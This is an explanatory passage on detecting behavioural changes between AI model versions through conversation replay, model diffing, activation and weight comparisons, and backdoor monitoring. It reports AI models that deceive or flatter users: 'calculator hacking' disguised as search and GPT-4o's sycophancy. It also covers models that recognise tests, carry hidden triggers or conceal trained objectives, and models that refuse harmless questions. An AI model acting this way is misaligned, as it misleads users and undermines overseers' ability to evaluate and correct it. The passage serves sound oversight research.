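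Williams and colleagues' worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Much of the error remained, and that part must have come from differences between the test set-up and the live product. Without those differences, their forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. In a retrospective test, the audit did find calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the version that introduced it. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one, fairly common behaviour.

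Replay is harder when a model uses tools, because an unreleased version could do damage if it acted on live systems. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had little information, its imitations were easy to spot, and a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the relevant code and records of earlier tool responses, that figure rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

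People outside OpenAI don't have access to its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried replaying WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Replaying these conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. But the errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when models use tools or carry out long tasks as for the other kinds. WildChat contains few such conversations.

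The tester can also have an auditing model write the inputs. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, uses one to hold invented conversations with the model being tested, to try to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. An auditing model can follow up a suspicious answer and look for behaviour too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations. Because these conversations are designed to cause failures, the results don't show how often failures happen in normal use.

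Petri and WildChat nevertheless ranked 11 models in almost the same order, agreeing on which model was better in 53 of 55 possible pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. Behaviour in ordinary conversations may indicate how safe a model is more broadly, including its tendency towards serious misbehaviour. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts, in which case an update could improve a model's score without reducing its rare, serious faults.

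A hospital deciding whether to accept an update would learn most from testing it on its own past cases, where privacy rules allow. The OpenAI study left out business customers and conversations with file attachments, so its results may not apply to a system that reads medical records. The hospital would still need invented cases for dangerous situations that its records don't contain.

### Finding differences that nobody specified

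Whatever inputs they use, testers who score only accuracy and known kinds of misbehaviour will miss other changes. Model diffing methods search for differences between two models without anyone specifying those differences in advance. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods that use only the models' outputs. Both started from two models' responses to the same 1,000 WildChat prompts.

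In the approach based on language models, one model reads each pair of responses and lists the differences. Software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a claim, such as "the new version gives shorter answers". If fewer than 65% of the differences in a group point to the same version, the researchers discard the group.

The alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into nameable features. A separate "reader" model processes the responses of the models under comparison, so the method doesn't need those models' own activations. The researchers record which of the reader's features become active and select those whose frequency differs most between the two sets of responses. A language model then turns these features into claims.

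The researchers then tested each claim on 500 new prompts. A judge model saw both responses, without knowing which version the claim was about, and decided which one showed the behaviour more strongly, if either did. From its verdicts they calculated

frequency = (pairs in which the judge finds the behaviour) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs in which the predicted version shows it more) / (pairs in which the judge finds it)

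Earlier work used a single score equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted version, scores 0.1. So does one that appears in every pair but in the predicted version only 55% of the time. An overseer would want to treat these behaviours very differently, since the rare but reliable one could be dangerous.

One test used a Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. The language-model method's claim had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). A tester who sorted the claims by frequency would have found it far below the claim that the model's answers were shorter. Only the language-model method detected this large drop in length, from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

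Kempf and colleagues also compared two real versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found differences that Google had not documented. Using the language-model method, they found that the newer version used tables to organise information. Using the feature-based method, they found that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which is how the model draws a table. They confirmed the change by counting tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer version's. The feature-based method was better at finding such details, while the language-model method usually gave descriptions that a non-specialist could use. But the claims about this pair were on average only 63% and 72% accurate, compared with over 87% for the deliberately altered models, so real updates may be harder to describe.

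Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. They correctly identified that it gave shorter answers and repeated itself, but they missed the assumption. The assumption did show when the model was asked what to wear to a wedding, but there was almost no sign of it in the responses to the 1,000 WildChat prompts. Only 57 of those prompts were likely to bring it out. When the team collected 200 responses to each of the 57 from both the altered and the original model, fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two.

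This failure suggests that prompts shouldn't be fixed in advance. Researchers at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts, compare the responses of two models and decide what to try next. An agent has up to ten rounds and can request five responses per prompt from each model. The researchers instructed it to start by assuming the models are identical, to look for cases that contradict its own theory, and to report no difference if the evidence is weak. They ran it from 50 different starting prompts for each pair of models.

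Some of the differences it found would matter to an overseer. When refusing requests about weapons or violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added the number of a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes misread the line breaks in code and so missed a real error, which Gemini 3 Flash caught. Another model selected these as among the most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair, so they don't show how useful a typical finding is. The researchers report that spot checks supported them.

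The researchers tested the agents on cases where the right answer was already known. They first gave the agents two copies of the same model, and the agents rarely reported a difference. They then gave one copy a hidden rule with a trigger, such as replying in French when the prompt has fewer than 30 words. One agent worked out that the model switched to French for prompts under about 175 characters, which is close to the truth. In general, the agents were better at identifying how the behaviour had changed than what triggered the change. In one case, spelling mistakes in the prompt triggered British spelling, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained a spelling mistake, and one agent reported an irrelevant difference in how the model described itself.

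The researchers also checked whether access to the old version helped. They made subtle changes to a model, such as answers about 10% longer or different indentation in code, and gave some agents only the altered model. Agents that could compare it with the old version almost always did better. An agent with only the altered model cannot know that the model used to indent code differently. This is direct evidence for keeping the old version available after an update.

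The agents also failed to find the Gemma model's assumption about its user. Google DeepMind blames the altered model, because its training had caused many other differences that were easier to notice. Those differences were real, and a developer would want to know about them. But the defence is only partly convincing, because a diffing agent can write any prompt, including the question about the wedding, and none of the runs reported the one change the researchers had intended. An overseer can't assume that the most noticeable differences are the most important.

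### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented example of a before-and-after comparison that went wrong comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025, and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, three days later.

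OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new ratings probably made the model even more agreeable.

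In its first account, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI called the fuller one an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

Before the release, OpenAI compared the new version with the old. The results of its automated tests, in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so they were not designed to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

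The doubts came from expert testers, OpenAI staff who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves. Some said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its release process measured it.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and its testers' vague unease, and it released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was putting the results of automated tests and A/B tests above its testers' judgment. But the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects points out that models often seem odd during development, and that it can be very difficult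 to pin down what is wrong with one. A company that held back every model somebody found slightly strange might never release anything.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Over the weekend it monitored usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI stated at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many people to the change.

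Several of the methods described above could have caught the problem, although the studies did not test them on this update. The simplest is to give both versions a fixed set of prompts in which users propose bad ideas or seek approval for harmful decisions, and compare how often each version agrees. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Such tests work only if someone has already thought of the problem, as people at OpenAI had in this case.

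Replaying recent conversations would probably have worked too, because the behaviour was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. But the grader would have needed to check for sycophancy, or for anything unusual, and the replay would have needed to include users' saved memories, because OpenAI found that these made the problem worse in some cases. Breaking the results down by type of conversation might also have helped, because a change that is harmless in coding questions can be dangerous when people ask for deeply personal advice, and OpenAI had not appreciated how many people used ChatGPT for this.

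Output-based model diffing seems particularly well suited to this case because a tendency to praise users' plans is broad, frequent and visible in the text, like the style changes that Kempf and colleagues detected between Gemini versions. A report that the new version endorsed users' decisions in, say, 30% more conversations would have made the testers' unease specific. Somebody would still have had to recognise the change as a fault, since a report that the new version was warmer and more supportive could have been taken as good news. More A/B testing of the same kind would not have helped, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the fault was that the model had become too good at producing answers people liked.

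### Rare behaviours, recognised tests and unreliable graders

Even a large test can miss a behaviour that appears once in thousands of conversations. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 responses. OpenAI puts the detection limit of its replay method at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, but if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, it would happen around 50 times a week. Testers can improve their chances of finding rare failures by concentrating on conversations where a failure seems likely. They then have to correct the estimated rate for that selection, and the method depends on guessing correctly where to look.

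A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already influenced the results of some safety tests. This is a particular problem when comparing versions, because a new version that is better at recognising tests may score better than the old one even though it behaves no better with real users.

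Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests were by asking GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every set of conventional tests they tried. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so they also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how it was being overseen or scored. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones, and 62–76% of tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks. These results strongly support including real conversations in any comparison, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

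Replay and the model-diffing methods both depend on language models to judge responses, and these judges make mistakes. When Kempf and colleagues investigated the Gemma model, their judge classified one travel article as assuming a female reader and another as not doing so, although both recommended modest clothing "especially for women". On English prompts, two judge models gave conflicting results about which version made the assumption more often.

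Graders may also favour some models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI model acting as judge might be lenient towards other OpenAI models when it compares them with competitors' models. They repeated their ranking with a different judge and got almost the same order, but OpenAI also made that judge, so the check doesn't rule out a bias shared by both judges.

Even a small error rate in the grader can hide a change in a rare behaviour. Suppose a new version misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 responses, and a grader catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The tester sees about 110 flags. If the next update doubles the misbehaviour, she sees about 120, an increase she could easily dismiss as noise. To correct for this, she needs people to check a sample of flagged and unflagged responses. She needs a new sample for each version, because an update can change how the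 model writes and so change the grader's error rate.

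## Comparing the internals of two versions

Kempf and colleagues tested two output-only methods on a Gemma model that had learned an assumption about the user in training. Both methods missed it because very few of their prompts brought it out. An analyst who can look inside both versions of a model depends less on finding the right prompt. Training changes weights that the model uses on every input, so an update may leave traces in the activations, or in the probabilities of words the model almost never writes, even when its answers stay the same.

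Suppose that, in a sentence about the weather, an update raises the probability that the next word is "chocolate" from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. A tester who samples the next word would need about 100,000 samples to see "chocolate" once, but an analyst who can read the probabilities would easily see the change.

Most internal comparisons require the weights of both versions. The versions usually also have to share a design, so that each activation in one has a counterpart in the other. Developers have the weights of their own models. Outsiders have them when a company publishes both the original and the fine-tuned weights, but a hospital that uses a model through an API has neither. Researchers mostly test these methods on models they have deliberately altered, because they then know what a correct finding would be.

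### Subtracting activations on unrelated text

The simplest comparison is to run both versions on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method called the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

1. The analyst takes 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the new training data.
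2. She runs both versions on them and records the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
3. For each position *j*, she averages the difference over all the passages:

   δ(*j*) = average of [*h*(new, *j*) − *h*(old, *j*)]

4. She translates each average into words. One way is to give the model a prompt whose pattern is to repeat the last item, insert δ in place of that item, and record which tokens the model predicts.
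5. She adds a multiple of δ to the new version's activations while it answers everyday questions. This technique, known as steering, exaggerates whatever δ represents.

Differences that depend on a particular passage tend to cancel out in the average, which leaves whatever the training added to every passage. One test model was a Qwen2.5-7B that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Its δ translated into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee". An overseer who had read only the numbers in the training data would have had no reason to suspect a preference for cats.

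The team tried the method on 33 test models, built from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about how to bake a cake, from invented documents. Six had been trained on bad advice that caused emergent misalignment, and six had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The last was the model with a preference for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the readings, sent up to five prompts to both versions, and described what the training had been for. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had no readings but could send 50 prompts.

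Getting the details right was harder. The agent with the readings scored at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy and completeness on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them. An analyst would therefore often learn that an update concerned baking, but not which false claims it had trained into the model. But the method takes little compute, since it requires no training and uses only the first few tokens of each passage.

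### Whether the test models are too easy to read

Minder and colleagues warn that these results may be due largely to how researchers make test models. Every example in a narrow dataset is about the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions on that data by representing the subject all the time, even when the text is about something else.

To test this explanation, they removed the trace from the new version and left the rest of its activations alone:

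*h*(edited) = *h*(new) + *P*[*h*(old) − *h*(new)], where *P* = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Here *P* picks out the part of the activations along δ, so the formula restores only that part to its old value. This edit made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests the trace was a form of overfitting. The result for the third, a Gemma model, was unclear because almost any such edit disrupted that model.

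The researchers then mixed ordinary web text into the training data. One ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning documents was enough to weaken the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agents averaged at most 2 out of 5. Weaker learning can't fully explain the weaker trace, because most of the models still learned the false facts, although a Llama model learned them noticeably less well. The researchers also found little or no trace from ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

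How much this matters to an overseer depends on the update. If a hospital fine-tunes a model only on records from its own cardiology department, the result probably resembles the test models, and subtracting activations may work well. A large developer's general update is more like the mixed data. Developers also have a good reason to mix in older examples, which limits forgetting, so they may remove the trace without intending to hide what they trained the model to do.

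### Comparing the probability of every token

A weaker trace may still show in the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, search for it by comparing the raw score ℓ that each version gives to token *v* after a piece of text *x*:

Δ(*v*, *x*) = ℓ(new, *v*, *x*) − ℓ(old, *v*, *x*)

The recommended sample is the first 30 positions in each of about 1,000 passages of ordinary text, which gives 30,000 places to compare. At each place, the analyst lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most from the old version to the new one. She then ranks the tokens by how many lists they appear in. A token that the update has made slightly more likely everywhere will rise to the top of the ranking, even if neither version would ever write it in those places.

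The method uses the two versions' token scores, not their activations or weights. Log probabilities work as well as raw scores, because converting raw scores to log probabilities subtracts the same number from every token's score at a given place, which doesn't change how the differences rank. But the analyst needs a value for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and APIs that return probabilities usually give only the top few. In practice, this method too is therefore mainly for developers and people who study open models. The two versions must also divide text into the same tokens.

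Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with activation differences on a small Qwen model that had learned the false facts about cakes. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixture they tried, with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, and an agent given those tokens scored higher. But they translated the activation differences with a simpler method that Minder and colleagues had found less effective, and they tested only one family of models. The experiment is therefore better evidence that readable traces can survive mixing than that Diff Mining is generally the stronger method.

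A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had taught 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, then trained to hide them. This model is an open counterpart of the one that put chocolate in recipes. In an earlier auditing exercise with such a model, some teams failed to uncover the hidden objective after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. On ordinary web text, "chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 12.5% of positions in the text, and "Kotlin", a programming language named in one of the claims, was among them at 14.9%.

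The results still depended on the choice of text. Comparing the versions on multilingual passages turned up colour names, which relate to a claim about answers in Spanish, while comparing them on school mathematics problems turned up "odds", from a claim about how to express probabilities.

The one-third figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers matched tokens to a list of claims they already had. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would know where to start asking questions but not what the model did with chocolate, and a token such as "population" could relate to almost anything. The researchers did not report what another method would have found on this model.

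Some tokens could mislead her. Mixing ordinary web text into the training often boosted pornographic words, although the false facts were unrelated to pornography. The researchers suggest either that web text contains such language or that the extra training restored words that earlier training had suppressed.

Real updates usually cover several subjects, so the team also tried to separate them. They arranged the positive differences in a table *M*, with a row for each place and a column for each token, and approximated it as the product of two smaller tables:

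*M* ≈ *WH*, with no negative numbers in *W* or *H*

Each row of *H* is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and *W* records how strongly each group appears at each place. For a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and computer code, one group consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another consisted mostly of programming words. A third contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented documents, so it reflected the format of the training data rather than its subject.

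### The main directions of a weight change

Activations and token scores both depend on the text the analyst chooses, but the difference between two sets of weights does not. For any table of weights in the model, she can subtract the old values from the new ones and split the result into a sum of simple parts:

Δ*W* = *W*(new) − *W*(old) = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition. In each part, *v* is a direction in the table's input, *u* is the direction in which its output shifts in response, and σ is the size of the effect. The parts are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. For example, the change with rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) has only one part. Its *u* and *v* both point along (2, 1) and its σ is 1, so this change can move the output only along (2, 1), whatever the input.

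In the workshop paper *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) keep only the first and largest part of each change, so that each table becomes *W*(old) + σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ, and examine the resulting model. The idea is that a hidden behaviour may be concentrated in this part while the effects of training the model to deny it are not. According to *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, the same kind of truncation isolates the implanted behaviour and discards the effects of the training against confession.

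They tested this on the 56 models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each model has one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattering deference or a secret loyalty to a country, and does not admit to it when asked. Truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models that had learned it from transcripts of conversations.

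A second technique performed about as well. It exaggerates the differences between two models' token scores while one of them writes. It can also work without the old version, using a reference model instructed to behave safely instead.

The gap between the two kinds of training is another reason to be cautious about test models. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and that auditing was harder still when models were better trained not to confess. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise argues that a test model's interpretability depends strongly on how researchers trained it. Developers commonly use demonstrations to teach deployed models how to respond, so the weaker result, from models trained on demonstrations, is probably the better guide to real updates.

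Weight differences can also help an overseer monitor a model in use. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, keep the 20 largest directions from each of two weight tables in every layer. For each token, they calculate how closely the activations *a* line up with each output direction *u*:

similarity = (*a* · *u*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*u*‖)

The method records the highest and lowest similarity for each direction in ordinary conversations, then flags any input that falls outside that range. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the *n*th input sets a new high or low on a given direction is about 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

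They tested the method on models with backdoors, hidden rules that make a model comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged 93–100% of the responses to prompts with the trigger, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it flagged only 67%. The researchers think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations.

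The method caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on five models that had acquired backdoors through reinforcement learning. BEAT, a detector that does not use the model's internals, caught at most 32% at a 2% false-alarm rate. A simple measure of how far the activations had moved caught between 11.5% and 97.4%.

Results were less consistent for three models that researchers had trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter. The method flagged between 36% and 95% of responses to questions about the forgotten subject.

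An overseer can use these alarms without knowing the trigger in advance, but an alarm sounds only when somebody uses the trigger. Before deployment, she would have to find the trigger in a collection of conversations, which may not contain it.

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three ordinary chat models by running a million conversations through each and reading those that lined up most and least with each direction. Emoji appeared in the descriptions of 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This is evidence that weight differences can reveal something about products that were not built as test models.

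The comparison with OLMo's public training data was less encouraging. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the samples the researchers checked, but no direction reflected it. They argue that training on a subject does not necessarily change a model's behaviour much. That may be right, but the method could also have missed a real change.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) tries to skip the search by training an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words. The experiments are a proof of concept on hidden behaviours and newly learned facts. An analyst would still have to check the description, because it comes from the model under investigation.

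### Learning one set of features for both models

None of these methods divides the two versions' activations into matching features. An analyst could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each version, but she would then have to work out which features in one list correspond to which in the other. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list for both models. In the form that Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, use as their starting point, it calculates

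*z* = TopK(½[*E*(old)*h*(old) + *E*(new)*h*(new)])

*ĥ*(old) = *D*(old)*z*  and  *ĥ*(new) = *D*(new)*z*

The tables *E* turn each version's activations into feature strengths, TopK keeps only the strongest, and the tables *D* rebuild the activations from the resulting list *z*. Training adjusts all four tables to minimise

‖*h*(old) − *ĥ*(old)‖² + ‖*h*(new) − *ĥ*(new)‖²

Every feature has a column *d*(old) in one rebuilding table and a column *d*(new) in the other. The analyst compares their lengths:

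*r* = ‖*d*(new)‖ / (‖*d*(old)‖ + ‖*d*(new)‖)

A value near 0.5 means both versions use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 suggests the feature belongs only to the new version.

That suggestion can be wrong. Earlier crosscoders kept the list short with a penalty, λ Σ *z*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢ(old)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(new)‖), instead of TopK, and this penalty can make a shared feature look new. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and its true size is 0.2 in the old version and 0.5 in the new one. For each version, training moves the length *n* to the value that minimises (size − *n*)² + λ*n*, which is size − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the lengths become 0 and 0.3, so *r* is 1. The feature looks entirely new, although its true size in the old version was 40% of its size in the new one.

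Kassem and colleagues cite earlier work that found this shrinkage in practice, along with a related error called decoupling. In decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with different features for the two models, so an analyst may think the update removed one concept and added another.

Limiting the number of active features, as TopK does, avoids the penalty and its shrinkage, but after narrow fine-tuning it can leave a small change with no feature, even if that change has a large effect on behaviour. Most of the activations are the same in both versions, so the crosscoder rebuilds them best by using its limited number of active features for what the versions share.

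Delta-Crosscoder addresses this in three ways. It reserves 80% of the list for features that may differ between versions. It trains partly on answers that each version wrote to general prompts, and runs both versions on both answers, which brings out differences in how they respond. And it adds a term to the training objective that rewards the reserved features, *z*(Δ), for predicting the difference between the two sets of activations:

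‖[*h*(new) − *h*(old)] − [*D*(new) − *D*(old)]*z*(Δ)‖²

Because shared features are left out of this term, they can't absorb the change.

The researchers tested the method on ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models whose training had introduced false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a preference for cats. For each model, they took the three features with the most extreme *r*, read the texts that activated those features most, and steered the model with them. By their own criteria, they found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour in each of the ten models. A crosscoder that only set aside some shared features succeeded on six, and crosscoders that only limited the number of active features succeeded on four or five.

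The results were closer in the comparison with activation differences. A grading model that was given only the features' top texts and a few steered answers did about as well at identifying false facts and bad advice, equally well on the secret word, and worse on the love of cats.

Using a crosscoder takes much more computation than subtracting activations. The team trained theirs on about 200 million tokens, and an analyst has to train a new one for each pair of versions. When the team had the fine-tuning data, they included it in training by default. An outside auditor often would not have that data, but the team reports that leaving it out did not change the overall results.

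To check that the extra term doesn't create false differences, they compared two identical copies of a Llama model. Every reserved feature had an *r* within 0.01 of 0.5, which is good evidence that the method doesn't raise false alarms when nothing has changed. The test doesn't show that, when the versions differ, a feature labelled as new was absent from the old one. In its experiments on emergent misalignment, the team found that such a feature can already have an effect in the old version.

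### The personas behind a broad change

In 2025, OpenAI researchers looked for the cause of emergent misalignment by comparing a model's features before and after the narrow training that produces it. According to Kassem and colleagues, the researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on the original and fine-tuned models' activations over the same dataset, subtracted one set of feature strengths from the other, and searched about 1,000 of the top features for relevant "personas", patterns that correspond to a kind of character.

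They found directions that control the misbehaviour and exist in both models, but become reliably active only after fine-tuning. This could explain why the change is so broad. If the training strengthens a persona the model already had, it does not have to teach harmful answers subject by subject, because that persona can influence answers on any subject.

Kassem and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The texts that most activated the main feature included cryptocurrency speculation and exploitative role-play. Strengthening this feature in the original model made the model give harmful answers. In the models trained on bad medical advice, strengthening it often produced reckless financial suggestions rather than reckless medical ones, so the feature was not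 limited to the subject of the training.

They also found a second feature that controlled refusals. When it was stronger, the models refused harmless questions, and when it was weaker, they complied with harmful requests. An overseer who knew only that the training data contained bad advice might not have thought to test whether refusals had changed.

Strengthening a feature in the original model shows that the feature can cause misbehaviour, but not that the fine-tuned model depends on it. Researchers can test this by weakening the feature in the fine-tuned model. Doing so reduced misbehaviour, but by less than strengthening the feature had increased it in the original model. These results are good evidence that the persona is one cause of the broad change, though other pathways may contribute.

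Once a developer has identified such a feature, she could measure how active it is on ordinary prompts before and after every update. A rise would be a reason to investigate, even if no test question had yet produced a harmful answer. The check would not detect a harmful change that worked through some other feature.

### New abilities or new uses of old ones

The persona findings suggest that an update can change behaviour greatly without adding any features. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, present evidence that some reasoning training works this way. They asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could reproduce by steering the model it was trained from.

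1. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking.
2. For each kind, they trained a direction which, when added to the original model's activations, makes it take that kind of step.
3. They had the original model solve new problems. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose a kind of step, then steered the original model towards it.
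4. They calculated how much of the gap in accuracy this hybrid closed:

   recovery = (hybrid − original) / (reasoning model − original)

For four models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap between the original and reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems, with steering on only about 5–12% of tokens. On school mathematics, the original Qwen2.5-32B got 69.5% right, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. In a control test on two of the model pairs, steering in random directions made the original model worse, so the gains depended on which directions were used.

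Four models that had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning recovered much less, about 11% on average, and the two smallest gained almost nothing. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their method of finding directions may work less well for the imitating models. The hybrid consults the reasoning model throughout, so the experiment shows that the original model can carry out the steps with help, not that it could have chosen them itself. All the accuracy tests were in mathematics.

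If the conclusion holds more widely, an analyst who looks only for new features could miss most of what reinforcement learning changed. A feature for checking a result might have an *r* close to 0.5 because both versions represent it similarly, even if the new version uses it far more often. She should also record how often each shared feature is active in each version, and on which inputs. The comparison should include text that each version wrote itself, since a habit such as rechecking a calculation appears mainly in the model's own working.

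### Access, uses and failures

| Method | Access required | What it finds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Activations of both versions on about 10,000 short passages | The general subject of narrow training | The trace fades when the training data includes ordinary text, and the details are often missing |
| Diff Mining | Both versions' scores for every token, on about 1,000 passages | Words the update made more likely, including some linked to concealed behaviours | It gives words without the behaviour behind them, some words mislead, and the choice of passages affects the result |
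| Main directions of the weight difference | Both sets of weights, plus live activations for monitoring | Some hidden behaviours, and inputs that set off a backdoor | Truncation adds little for behaviours learned from transcripts, and monitoring can't reveal a trigger until somebody uses it |
| Crosscoders | Activations of both versions on about 200 million tokens, and enough computing power to train a crosscoder for each pair | Features that are stronger in one version, which the analyst can test by steering | A penalty can make shared features look new, and a limit on active features can hide small changes |
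| Changes in the activity of existing features | Activations of both versions, and a sparse autoencoder | Old features that the update made more active, such as a harmful persona | It misses anything the autoencoder has no feature for, and there may be about 1,000 candidates to check |

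## Tracing a change to its data and screening new data

AllenAI publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its OLMo 2 language models, as well as the final weights. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared a version from before preference training with one from after it. Both almost always refused harmful requests. But when the user added a harmless condition to the same request, such as a limit of 50 words, the newer version complied about 7% of the time, while the older one still refused. Xiao and Aranguri then set out to find which of the 378,341 response pairs in the preference data had caused the change.

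A developer who can answer that question can repair the data, and can also check what else came from the same source.

### Retraining without the suspected data

The exact test is to train the model again from the same starting point, leave out a group of suspected examples *S*, and compare the results:

effect of *S* = (average rate of the behaviour with *S*) − (average rate without *S*)

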